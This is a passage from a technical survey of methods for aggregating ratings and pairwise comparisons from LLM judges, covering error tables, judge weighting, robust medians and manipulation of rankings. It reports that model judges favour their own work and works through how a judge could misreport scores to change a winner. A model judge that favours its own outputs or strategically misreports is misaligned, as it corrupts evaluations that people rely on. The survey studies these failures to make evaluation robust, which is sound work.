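A developer who doesn't have the probabilities can average repeated scores instead. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to a better choice.

### Pooling distributions before rounding

A panel can combine its judges' distributions before reducing them to a single score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, do this with six small language models. If judge *j* gives score *k* the probability *pⱼₖ*, the pooled probability of that score is proportional to

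*exp((1/T) · Σⱼ αⱼ log pⱼₖ)*

The weights *αⱼ* add up to 1, and a small neural network trained on labelled examples sets them separately for each item. *T* controls how sharply the pool concentrates on the most likely scores, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.7. The final score is the mean of the pooled distribution.

Suppose one judge assigns 90% probability to a score of 4 out of 5 and 2.5% to each other score, while a second judge assigns 20% to each of the five scores. Their means are 3.88 and 3, which average 3.44. With equal weights, the pooled distribution has a mean of 3.70, because the second judge has no preference among the scores and so pulls the result down less. However, a judge who gives the correct score almost no probability can nearly eliminate it, unless that judge's weight is very small.

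Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten combinations of dataset and rating scale. Its average rank correlation with human labels was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for pooling the same distributions with equal weights. Both methods keep the distributions, so this comparison shows only the value of adjusting the weights for each item. The evidence for keeping the distributions comes from a separate test, in which the mean of a judge's distribution usually agreed with human labels better than its most likely score did.

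The method's advantage over two stronger alternatives was inconclusive. Those alternatives, a pool with fixed weights based on the judges' errors and the best single judge for each combination, both averaged 0.341. With six more combinations added, the method beat the best single judge by 0.039 on average and in 12 of 16 combinations. Some combinations shared examples, so they were not 16 independent tests.

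### Asking for a comparison directly

Wang and Shah assume that each reviewer's scores match that reviewer's own ranking, so their theorems cover ranks computed from scores but not comparisons that an evaluator makes directly. Wang and Shah concede that the assumption may fail when crowd workers answer quickly.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring against direct comparison in seven experiments with 100 crowd workers each. Some workers gave each item a number, such as an estimate of the distance between two cities, and others compared pairs of items. Comparisons derived from the distance estimates were wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. Direct comparison was faster and had the lower error rate in all seven experiments, though for advertising taglines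 the difference in error was small (29% for direct comparison and 31% for scoring).

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information. The theorem applies to ranks derived from existing scores, but a direct comparison is a new measurement. Shah and colleagues argue that people compare two items without first scoring each one in their heads.

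A score can still be more useful than a comparison, which gives only a winner. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, given enough judgments and equal numbers of scores and comparisons, which works better depends on how noisy each is and on the range of the items' qualities, but not on the number of items. Shah and colleagues suggest first measuring the noise on a few items whose true values are known.

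People also seem to agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetics, individual rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. Annotators also differed in how often they chose either end of the five-point scale, from 10% of ratings for one to 81% for another.

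Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report that ratings and direct comparisons of the same chatbot responses disagreed on about 60% of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In most of these disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners on 14% of all pairs for people and 9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Among only the pairs where both methods produced a winner, the figures were 34% and 38%.

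Some of this is noise. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, the two agreed only 63% of the time, counting some ties as half an agreement. Whether people rated or compared responses still affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

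Finer scores conflict with comparisons less often. *TrustJudge* scored responses out of 100 and took the mean of each score distribution. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this reduced the share of pairs with conflicting scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%. Another option is to collect both scores and comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines them, treating them as two noisy measurements of the same underlying quality.

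### Choosing the best of four responses

The harm from ties is clearest in best-of-K selection. In Landesberg's best-of-four study, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Its overall correlation with the reference labels overstated its ability to choose among responses to the same prompt, because 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts.

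Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the other four responses. Calibrating five judges by fitting an increasing function to the labels raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average, but the quality of the responses they selected barely changed because an increasing function cannot break ties.

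Direct comparisons had mixed results. The table gives the share of the possible improvement over random choice that each method captured:

| Test | Judge | Sample | Scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two | GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, some pairs compared | GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, all six pairs compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
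| Best of four, all six pairs compared | GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response. In the two tests that compared every pair, comparisons did worse than scores and used more than twice as many tokens. Those tests were small. They must also have differed from the larger studies in more than the number of comparisons, because GPT-5's scores captured 79.8% of the possible improvement in one of them but only about 21% in the larger studies. Landesberg concludes that the benefit depends on the judge and the task, and cites evidence that direct comparison can amplify a judge's biases. A good result on pairs may not carry over to larger sets, so a developer who plans to choose among four responses needs to test both methods on sets of four.

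## Estimating which evaluators to trust

Most of the methods so far count every evaluator equally. A developer who suspects that some judges are unreliable would rather give them less weight, but often has no verified answers to check them against. The only evidence is then the judgments themselves, and no single kind of judgment exposes every fault:

| Fault | Trace in scores | Trace in direct comparisons |
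|---|---|---|
| Severity | A mean above or below the other judges' | None, because it affects both items equally |
| Random answering | Low correlation with other judges, and scores that change when repeated | Preference cycles, and verdicts that change when repeated |
| Contradictory preferences | None, because scores always imply a consistent order | Preference cycles |
| Consistent bias | Disagreement with any judges who don't share it | Disagreement with any judges who don't share it |

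Direct comparisons of every pair are better than scores for finding unreliable judges because they can reveal contradictions that scores cannot. If a judge prefers Q to R, R to P and P to Q, a developer can see that it has contradicted itself without knowing which answer is best. Only scores reveal how strict a judge is, but strictness does not harm a ranking if every judge has scored every item.

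The baseline for this test is a judge that picks winners at random. It produces a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of comparing three items in pairs are cycles. Four answers are too few for the test, because a random judge has a 37.5% chance of producing no cycles. Sixteen answers contain 560 triples, in which a random judge would produce about 140 cycles. The test can also detect a judge that gives the same arbitrary verdict every time at temperature 0, even though repeating the question would not.

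A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. If the other judges don't share this preference, they will sometimes disagree with it, but the disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong. If they do share it, neither scores nor comparisons will reveal it.

### Dawid–Skene error tables

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for jointly estimating the correct ratings and each judge's errors. On a scale with *K* points, each judge has a *K* × *K* table. The cell in row *m* and column *n* is the probability that the judge rates an item *n* when its true rating is *m*.

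Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, apply the method to language models. The fit alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current tables, calculate the probability of each possible true rating for each item. The probability of rating *k* is proportional to how common *k* is overall, multiplied by each judge's probability of giving the rating it gave if *k* were correct.
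2. Using those probabilities, recalculate how common each true rating is and fill in the tables again. Each item counts towards row *m* in proportion to its probability of having a true rating of *m*.

Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, one judge is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first judge calls an answer good and the other two call it bad. The first verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 95/5, or 19, and each of the others multiplies them by 40/60. The odds that the answer is good are then 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%, although the majority called it bad.

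The tables also account for a judge's severity. If a strict judge usually gives a 3 to items whose true rating is 4, the first step treats its 3 as evidence for a 4.

Without labels, however, the judge's 95% can only be estimated from how well it agrees with the panel. The two steps usually start from the majority verdict or the average rating, so a judge that often disagrees with the majority initially appears inaccurate.

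Chen and colleagues had four small language models answer questions and then grade one another's answers. For each question, they kept the answer with the highest combined grade. Across four datasets, picking an answer at random scored 54.2 on average, and using the best single judge's grades scored 66.4. Averaging all four judges' grades scored 67.4, and using the error tables scored 67.8. Nearly all of that 0.4-point gain came from one set of mathematics problems.

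The tables also need a lot of data. A five-point scale requires 25 cells per judge, or 125 for a panel of five. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) found that 25% of the cells had fewer than five observations with 1,600 items, and 86% did with 50 items. Two methods from 2026 describe each judge with far fewer numbers.

### BT-sigma: one scale per judge

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, add a single number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. In their model, BT-sigma, the probability that judge *k* prefers item *i* to item *j* is

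*Prₖ(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)/σₖ))*

The item strengths *θ* are the same for every judge, but each judge has its own scale *σₖ*. When two items differ in strength by 1, a judge with a *σₖ* of 0.5 prefers the stronger item with 88% probability, and a judge with a *σₖ* of 5 prefers it with 55% probability. The analyst fits the strengths and scales together by maximising the likelihood of all the judges' comparisons.

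The reason that sharper judges get more weight appears when one differentiates the log-likelihood. If *pᵢⱼₖ* is judge *k*'s stated probability that *i* is better, the best fit satisfies this condition for each item *i*:

*Σₖ Σⱼ (1/σₖ) · (pᵢⱼₖ − Prₖ(i beats j)) = 0*

A gap of one percentage point between a judge's stated and predicted probabilities therefore counts ten times as much when *σₖ* is 0.5 as when it is 5. The sharper judge's predicted probability also changes about ten times as fast when the difference between two nearly equal strengths changes, so its evidence about that difference gets about 100 times the weight. If every *σₖ* were the same, the condition would weight all judges equally and reduce to matching their average probability.

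A judge gets a large *σₖ* if its probabilities stay near 50% on pairs that the shared ranking separates clearly, or if its confident verdicts often contradict that ranking. If a judge's preferences fit the ranking but it consistently overstates its confidence, a smaller *σₖ* accounts for this. Qian and colleagues therefore describe BT-sigma as a way to calibrate judges without labels.

They tested it with eight open-weight language models of about 3 to 9 billion parameters. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, which people scored for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. Every judge compared every pair in both orders, and Qian and colleagues averaged the two results to reduce position bias. The table gives rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100:

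| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, yes-or-no verdicts ("hard") | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, probabilities ("soft") | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-sigma, yes-or-no verdicts | 48.3 | **60.2** |
| BT-sigma, probabilities | **50.5** | 59.9 |

On SummEval, giving each judge its own scale raised the correlation by only 1.1 points over soft Bradley-Terry, and most of the gain was in coherence. The paper's significance tests compare the new methods with average win probability, so they don't show whether the 1.1-point gain could be due to chance. A version that used human labels to calibrate each judge's probabilities scored about 50.2, slightly below BT-sigma.

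One judge, Gemma 2 9B, did about as well alone on SummEval (50.4) as the whole panel did under BT-sigma, and it beat the panel on Topical-Chat (63.7). A developer without labels would not know in advance that Gemma was the best judge, but the result suggests that the weaker judges still had too much influence.

Yes-or-no verdicts sometimes worked better than probabilities. For how engaging the Topical-Chat replies were, BT-sigma scored 67.4 with verdicts and 63.5 with probabilities. On the same dataset, Phi-3.5-mini alone scored 43.2 with verdicts and 35.8 with probabilities. Qian and colleagues argue that when a judge's probabilities badly contradict one another, their sizes are mostly noise, which verdicts discard by keeping only the direction. But the advantage wasn't consistent. When they reduced the Topical-Chat panel, verdicts did better with three or four judges, and probabilities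 did better with five, six or seven.

Across the eight judges, the inverse of the estimated scale, 1/*σₖ*, correlated strongly with consistency, measured as the share of triples without a cycle (0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat). It correlated less with the judges' agreement with people (0.72 and 0.67). Both 1/*σₖ* and the cycle rate come from the same comparisons, so their close match doesn't independently confirm that a judge is good.

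Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for engagingness, but the highest possible rate among six replies is 0.40 if every pair has one winner. So their measure probably also counts cases in which a judge's preference reversed when the replies were shown in the opposite order.

BT-sigma needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which many commercial models don't provide. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fits essentially the same model to yes-or-no verdicts, with a discrimination *γₖ* in place of 1/*σₖ*. When ten judges ranked 20 chatbots, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for equal weights. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but it was practically tied with the second-place model, with strengths of 0.728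 and 0.725.

Equal weights can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Xu and colleagues simulated judges that differed in how well they could tell items apart, then calculated 95% confidence intervals for each item's strength. With equal weights, the intervals contained the true strength less and less often as comparisons accumulated, because they narrowed around biased estimates. The weighted model's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, but the simulated judges followed that model exactly.

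Judges A, B and C have provided far too little data for this kind of fit, since their scores imply only six comparisons each. With yes-or-no verdicts, the model can reproduce any one judge's order perfectly by letting that judge's *σₖ* shrink towards zero. Copying B's order, in which Q wins, fits the 18 comparisons exactly as well as copying C's, in which R wins, and both fit better than copying A's. Both of these best fits give A no influence, even though A's comparisons contain no cycles, because A agrees least with the other judges.

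### AGORA: discrimination and thresholds

Ahn's method, AGORA, works on scores instead of comparisons. It uses a graded-response model, which comes from educational testing. The probability that judge *j* gives item *i* a rating of *k* or higher is

*Pr(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αⱼθᵢ − βⱼₖ)))*

Here *θᵢ* is the item's quality, *αⱼ* is the judge's discrimination and *βⱼₖ* is the judge's threshold for rating *k*. A strict judge has high thresholds. Unlike the basic Rasch model, this model lets judges differ in discrimination as well as severity. On a five-point scale each judge has one discrimination and four thresholds, so a panel of five judges needs 25 numbers instead of 125 table cells.

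Suppose one judge has a discrimination of 2 and another has 0.5, and each has a 50% chance of giving a 4 or higher to an answer of quality 0.5. The sharper judge gives a 4 or higher to 73% of answers of quality 1 and 27% of answers of quality 0, while the other judge does so for 56% and 44%. A rating of 4 or higher therefore multiplies the odds that an answer's quality is 1 rather than 0 by 2.7 if it comes from the sharper judge, but by only 1.3 if it comes from the other.

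A judge's weight grows with the square of its discrimination. The model is equivalent to assuming that each judge perceives *θᵢ* plus random noise, with standard deviation proportional to 1/*αⱼ*, and compares the result with fixed cut-offs. The best way to average noisy measurements is to weight each by one over its variance, which here is proportional to *αⱼ²*. A judge with a discrimination of 2 therefore gets about 16 times the weight of a judge with a discrimination of 0.5.

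A judge's weight also depends on the item. A judge that gives a 5 to every decent answer may separate bad answers from decent ones, but its scores are little help in deciding which of two good answers is better. Ahn limits the influence of judges whose scores are uninformative on every item by using a prior that pulls weakly supported discrimination estimates towards zero.

The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models as judges. It covered the 1,600 SummEval summaries, 360 Topical-Chat replies and 19,725 English–German translations from a 2022 competition. Ahn also fitted each method to random samples of 50 items. The trimmed mean in the table discards the highest and lowest of the five scores for each item. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings:

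| Items | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all | 0.521 | 0.523 | 0.538 | 0.555 | **0.556** |
| SummEval, 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.545 | 0.529 | **0.550** |
| Topical-Chat, all | 0.672 | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.695 | **0.705** |
| Topical-Chat, 50 | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.678 | **0.696** |
| Translation, all | 0.416 | 0.406 | 0.418 | 0.423 | **0.426** |
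| Translation, 50 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.399 | **0.409** |

AGORA beat Dawid–Skene by 0.001 to 0.010 with all the items and by 0.010 to 0.021 with 50 items. The larger gap is what one would expect if Dawid–Skene had too little data to estimate its error tables. On SummEval with 50 items, the trimmed mean came within 0.005 of AGORA without estimating anything about the judges.

With 50 items, AGORA kept most of its improvement over the mean when Ahn gave every judge the same discrimination, so that no judge was trusted more than another, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On SummEval, the correlation was 0.526 for the mean, 0.540 with equal discriminations and 0.550 with separate ones. The split was similar on Topical-Chat. With all the items, most of the improvement came from the separate discriminations.

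AGORA also did unusually well with the five judges in the main test. Ahn drew 30 random panels of five from a pool of 14 judges. With 50 items, AGORA beat the mean by an average of 0.008 on SummEval and 0.003 on Topical-Chat, and had essentially no advantage on translation. It still beat Dawid–Skene in at least 83% of the panels on each dataset.

### A signal that weighting will help

Weighting judges can't help much if they are all about equally good. Ahn's agreement dispersion is a way to check this before collecting labels. To compute it, one calculates each judge's average rank correlation with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by their mean.

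The earlier correlations were −0.2 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C. Each judge's average correlation with the other two is therefore 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. Dividing the standard deviation of these averages, 0.16, by their mean, 0.2, gives a dispersion of 0.82 before rounding the standard deviation. Ahn's main panel had a dispersion of 0.29 on SummEval and 0.15 on Topical-Chat. A value of 0.82 would be a strong signal with hundreds of items, but with four answers it may be chance.

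Across 60 random panels with 50 items each, dispersion had a rank correlation of 0.73 with AGORA's advantage over the mean on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat. With all 14 judges on SummEval, where dispersion was 0.21, AGORA scored 0.577 and the mean scored 0.572.

The benefit became large when Ahn added judges that gave random ratings. Adding up to eight of them to a panel of five or seven raised dispersion to about 1.1. On SummEval, the mean's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid–Skene's fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. The gains should be much smaller for a developer who has already removed obviously broken judges.

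High dispersion only shows that some judges agree with the panel more than others. A panel with one good judge and several that share a bias would also have high dispersion.

### Keeping or dropping weak judges

A simpler response to a weak judge is to remove it. Ahn tried this without labels, dropping the judge that agreed least with the others and averaging the rest. AGORA did better at every sample size on both datasets, by up to 0.016 on SummEval and 0.025 on Topical-Chat.

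When labels are available, there is a theoretical argument for keeping every judge. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge who is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because an analyst can reverse the first judge's verdicts. If judges err independently, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *a* is *log(a/(1 − a))*, which is 0.85 for 70%, −0.85 for 30% and zero only for 50%. An ideal predictor that knew how every judge behaved could never do worse with an extra judge, since it could ignore that judge.

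Li tested this on four benchmarks of paired answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges, using half of the labelled pairs for calibration and half for testing. Dropping judges helped before the combined probabilities were calibrated. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, keeping only the five most accurate judges raised accuracy from 73.9% to 79.3%.

After calibration, the full panel did better than the best five judges on all four benchmarks. Li measured this by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. On JudgeBench, the log loss was 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the best five. The largest difference was on RewardBench 2, where it was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five. More elaborate ways of choosing judges at best tied with the full panel, except in one case where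 keeping the ten most accurate judges did very slightly better.

These losses are suspiciously low. On JudgeBench, Li's calibration step raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 70.4% to 100%, even though the step only converts one probability into another and uses no information about which majorities were wrong. Most likely, the correct answer was coded the same way for every pair, so the calibration could reach 100% by always predicting that code. If so, the comparison is little help in deciding which judges to keep, although the theoretical argument still holds.

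*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) reports more believable errors than Li's. The study used seven judges, and its benchmarks included LLMBar, which Li also used. With 300 labels for fitting, the best type of method had a mean squared error of 0.186 on LLMBar, where always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Li used 53 judges on LLMBar, but the larger panel is unlikely to explain Li's log loss of only 0.012.

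Zhu and colleagues also show why an extra judge can hurt in practice. The most flexible way to combine judges is a table with a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. If each of seven judges can choose either answer or call a tie, there are 2,187 combinations, and a few hundred labels leave most of them without data. Simple weightings of the judges had a lower average error than these tables in 16 of 20 tests, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. When Zhu and colleagues let the tables use fewer judges, the best set usually had four or fewer.

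A weak judge is therefore worth keeping when it adds only one or two parameters to the method and there are enough labels to estimate them. Li recommends removing judges that often fail to return a readable verdict, because the missing answers add noise that calibration cannot correct.

### When the majority is wrong

Qian and colleagues argue that BT-sigma rewards internal consistency rather than agreement with the majority, so a consistent minority can gain influence. That can happen when the majority's judgments are noisy. But a judge also has to fit the shared ranking, which the other judges help determine, so Judge A loses all its influence even though it is perfectly consistent.

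Xu and colleagues prove a related limit. Reversing the sign of every item's strength and every judge's discrimination leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't show whether Q is the best answer and the judges tend to prefer better answers, or Q is the worst answer and the judges tend to prefer worse ones. Their model excludes the second possibility by requiring every discrimination to be positive. AGORA has the same requirement, and its software also reverses the quality scale if that scale correlates negatively with the judges' average scores.

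We can safely assume that a panel doesn't have everything backwards, but its judges may well share a preference for long answers. If most of them apply that preference consistently, the fitted strengths will partly measure length. The judges who favour length will then get high weights, and a judge who ignores it will look noisy. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

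## Limiting the damage one evaluator can do

The weighting methods above have to identify the bad judges. A developer can avoid this by choosing a rule that limits how far any one judge can move the result. A judge may break, for example by writing an answer that the scoring software can't read, or it may deliberately misreport its opinion to help a favourite. A rule that limits the effect of broken judges well can still reward dishonest ones.

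### Averages that survive bad scores

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of bad evaluators that can move the combined result arbitrarily far. Suppose five reward models give an answer 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and then the lowest one or two of them malfunction and output 1,000:

| Rule | All five work | One fails | Two fail | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 206 | 404.8 | 1/5 |
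| Trimmed mean | 7 | 8 | 339 | 2/5 |
| Median | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3/5 |

Dropping two scores from each end instead of one would raise the trimmed mean's breakdown point to 3/5, but it would leave only the median.

The median still moved from 7 to 9. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) describes a system in which five language models rate the harm in medical answers and the median decides. It states that if two jurors are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three. In the table, however, the three working models have a median of 8, while the panel's median is 9. With two unreliable jurors out of five, the median is only guaranteed to stay within the range of the other three scores. The system's code also gives a juror with unreadable output a harm score of 0, so a failure would count as evidence that the answer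 is harmless, although this never happened in the reported runs.

The breakdown point matters most for reward models, whose scores have no limits. A judge restricted to a scale from 1 to 10 can move the mean of five judges by at most 1.8 points. With *n* items, no z-score can exceed √(*n* − 1), which is 1.73 for four items and 9.95 for 100. The Borda count caps each evaluator's contribution to an item at *n* − 1 points. Even with these limits, one evaluator can still change which item wins.

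When judges score several criteria, a developer can take the median of each criterion separately or use the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. A computer finds it by starting from the mean and repeatedly taking a weighted average of the judges' scores, with each judge weighted by one over its distance from the current estimate. A judge far from the others therefore gets little weight on every criterion. With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

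### Attacks on combined rankings

The most an attacker can do to a combined ranking is reverse it completely, so Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, ask what share of the evaluators' rankings an attacker must change to reverse a given share of the pairs in the result. The attacker has to change many rankings if nearly all of them are the same, but if they are almost random, changing a small share can reverse the whole result. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the rankings can reverse more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking, which is the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the evaluators' rankings.

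When evaluators barely separate two items, a small attack can reverse their order, even if the evaluators agree about everything else. Goibert and colleagues compare this to fake reviews that lift a product just above similar ones. They propose treating such items as tied, so that there is no strict order for a small attack to change. This makes the result more robust, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose between the tied items.

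The Kemeny ranking does better in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), which simulates evaluators whose rankings scatter around a true order and then corrupts some of them. It was the most robust method under both kinds of corruption tested, followed by the Copeland rule, which counts majority contests. The two papers are compatible because one looks for the worst case and the other simulates evaluators who mostly agree. The Borda count can also be repaired with little computation. In the simulation, swapping neighbouring items in its ranking whenever a majority preferred the opposite order consistently recovered the Kemeny ranking.

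### Tests with injected failures

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, compared the mean with the geometric median on panels of language models. They had 13 open-weight models score responses from three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has human ratings from 0 to 4 on five criteria, HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between pairs of responses, and UltraFeedback has ratings by GPT-4. They formed panels of three judges and replaced between 10% and 50% of the individual scores with bad ones. The table gives typical errors (root mean square), in points:

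| Injected failure | Replacement score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every criterion | The two rules within 0.3 of each other |
| Inversion | The reference score flipped end to end | The two rules within 0.3 of each other |
| Random extremes | The top or bottom of the scale, at random for each criterion | Geometric median 1.18, mean about 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, 30% replaced) |
| Wild values | Numbers far outside the scale | Geometric median about 9.2, mean about 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% replaced) |
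| Unbiased noise | The reference score plus random noise | Mean slightly better |

The largest difference is the least useful because the geometric median's error of 9.2, on a scale from 0 to 4, makes its result worthless too. Rejecting any score outside the scale would remove most of the values that cause such errors before any averaging.

A median can do worse than a mean when failed judges return zeros. Suppose three judges are perfect except that each fails independently with the same probability and then gives a 0. If one fails, the median is still right and the mean is a third too low. If two fail, the median is 0 and the mean is a third of the correct value. The median has the lower mean squared error only if the probability of failure is below 1/6. At 30%, two or more judges fail on 22% of items. Random extreme scores do less harm to the median because two bad judges seldom agree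 on all five criteria, so they err in different directions.

Those random extremes are also the only case where the geometric median clearly beat taking the median of each criterion separately. With wild values, the two medians performed about equally well. On HelpSteer 3, they are the same rule because each item has a single score.

The paper's main comparison is between a panel of judges with 38 billion parameters in total and a single judge with 675 billion. With 30% of scores replaced by random extremes, the panel's error was 1.18 and the single judge's was 1.55. But the single judge had no other judges' scores to offset its bad ones. It is fairer to compare two rules for combining the same panel's scores, which gave errors of 1.18 and 1.45.

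Without injected failures, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and usually about 1% higher. Acharya and colleagues recommend it as a default because they consider this a small increase in exchange for protection against biased failures. On ordinary data, Ahn found that the plain median performed about as well as the mean on SummEval but clearly worse on Topical-Chat. One likely reason is that the median of five whole-number ratings is always a whole number, so it produces more ties than the mean.

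### How real judges fail

This protection is worthwhile only if real failures resemble the injected ones. Acharya and colleagues measured one kind of real failure, in which the software could not read a judge's output and recorded a zero. On average, this affected 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2, 3.4% on HelpSteer 3 and none on UltraFeedback. The smallest judge, Gemma 4B, failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 items. Failures can therefore be common for a particular judge and task, but a developer can recognize unreadable output and ask the judge again or leave the output out, as the researchers did in their comparison without injected failures.

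A robust average is most needed when wrong scores look plausible. The study didn't measure how often real judges produce anything like random extremes, and the most important next step, according to the study, is a large test on natural failures. In its unbiased-noise test, all three rules became more accurate as noisy copies of the reference scores replaced the judges' own, which suggests that the real judges' errors were already larger than the injected noise.

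Many of those errors are consistent biases. On UltraFeedback, the Claude models scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points too low, while several small models scored it too high by similar amounts. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that discuss images, had eleven models grade one another's conversations and their own. The judges' average scores ranged from 0.404 to 0.720, a slightly wider gap than the one between the best and worst models they graded. After the study adjusted for differences in leniency and ability, all eleven judges still favoured their own work, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. That bias adds only about a quarter of a point to a mean of eleven judges, so using a median instead would correct little. Calibration is a better way to remove differences in leniency, because a median may ignore a severe judge who ranks the work well.

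The injected failures also affected each judge independently, but real judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge's scores were close to the reference and found correlations of about 0.5 between judges. At that level, three judges provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. If two of the three share an error, the median will be wrong even if the third judge is right. In the Thai bar examination, a median would have discarded the 1s and 2s that the strict examiner gave for missing citations, whether or not that examiner had read the regulation correctly.

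### Mean and median on a legal benchmark

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 language models interview a simulated client and write a legal memo. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the results, but no judge scored a model from its own developer. The final score is the median when all three judges score and the mean when only two do.

Zhang and colleagues then recalculated 168,383 scores from full panels using the mean instead of the median. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results differed by an average of 0.035 to 0.066, depending on the measure. Just over half of the scores would have changed by more than 0.05 on two measures that depend heavily on professional judgment: whether the model asked the right questions and whether the memo addressed the right legal issues. The largest change was 0.333, the difference between a median of 1 and a mean of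 0.667 when two judges give 1 and the third gives 0.

They defend the median as a form of majority voting. The median is exactly the majority vote for a single yes-or-no item, but most of these scores are the share of several items that a memo satisfies. Suppose three judges check a memo against three items, and each judge passes only one item, different from the ones the others pass. Every judge gives a score of 1/3, so the median is 1/3, even though two of the three judges rejected each item. Taking a majority vote on each item first would give 0.

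The comparison shows that the choice of rule affects individual scores, but not which rule is more accurate. Averaging over hundreds of cases may cancel much of the difference. In a separate check on 422 items, the panel's verdicts matched the majority of three legal experts 95.5% of the time, but it did not compare the median with the mean.

Excluding a judge removes one source of favouritism, but it also leaves only two judges, so half of each judge's error goes into the result.

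### Lying to change the winner

In the running example, R wins on summed z-scores and Q wins the Borda count. B's favourite is Q, so B has a reason to lie when the panel uses z-scores. C's favourite is R, so C has a reason to lie when it uses the Borda count. Both can succeed:

| Panel's rule | Honest report | False report | Honest result | Result after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed z-scores | B: Q 8, R 7, S 4, P 1 | B: Q 10, all others 1 | R 2.20, Q 1.11 | Q 1.75, R 0.89 |
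| Borda count | C: R, Q, P, S | C: R, P, S, Q | Q 7, R 6 | R 6, Q 5 |

By exaggerating its scores, B raises Q's z-score from 1.10 to 1.73, the maximum possible with four items, and lowers R's from 0.73 to −0.58. B can also make Q win without misreporting its ranking. If it reports 10 for Q, 3 for R, 2 for S and 1 for P, Q still wins by 1.71 to 1.19, and checking only the ranks would not reveal the exaggeration.

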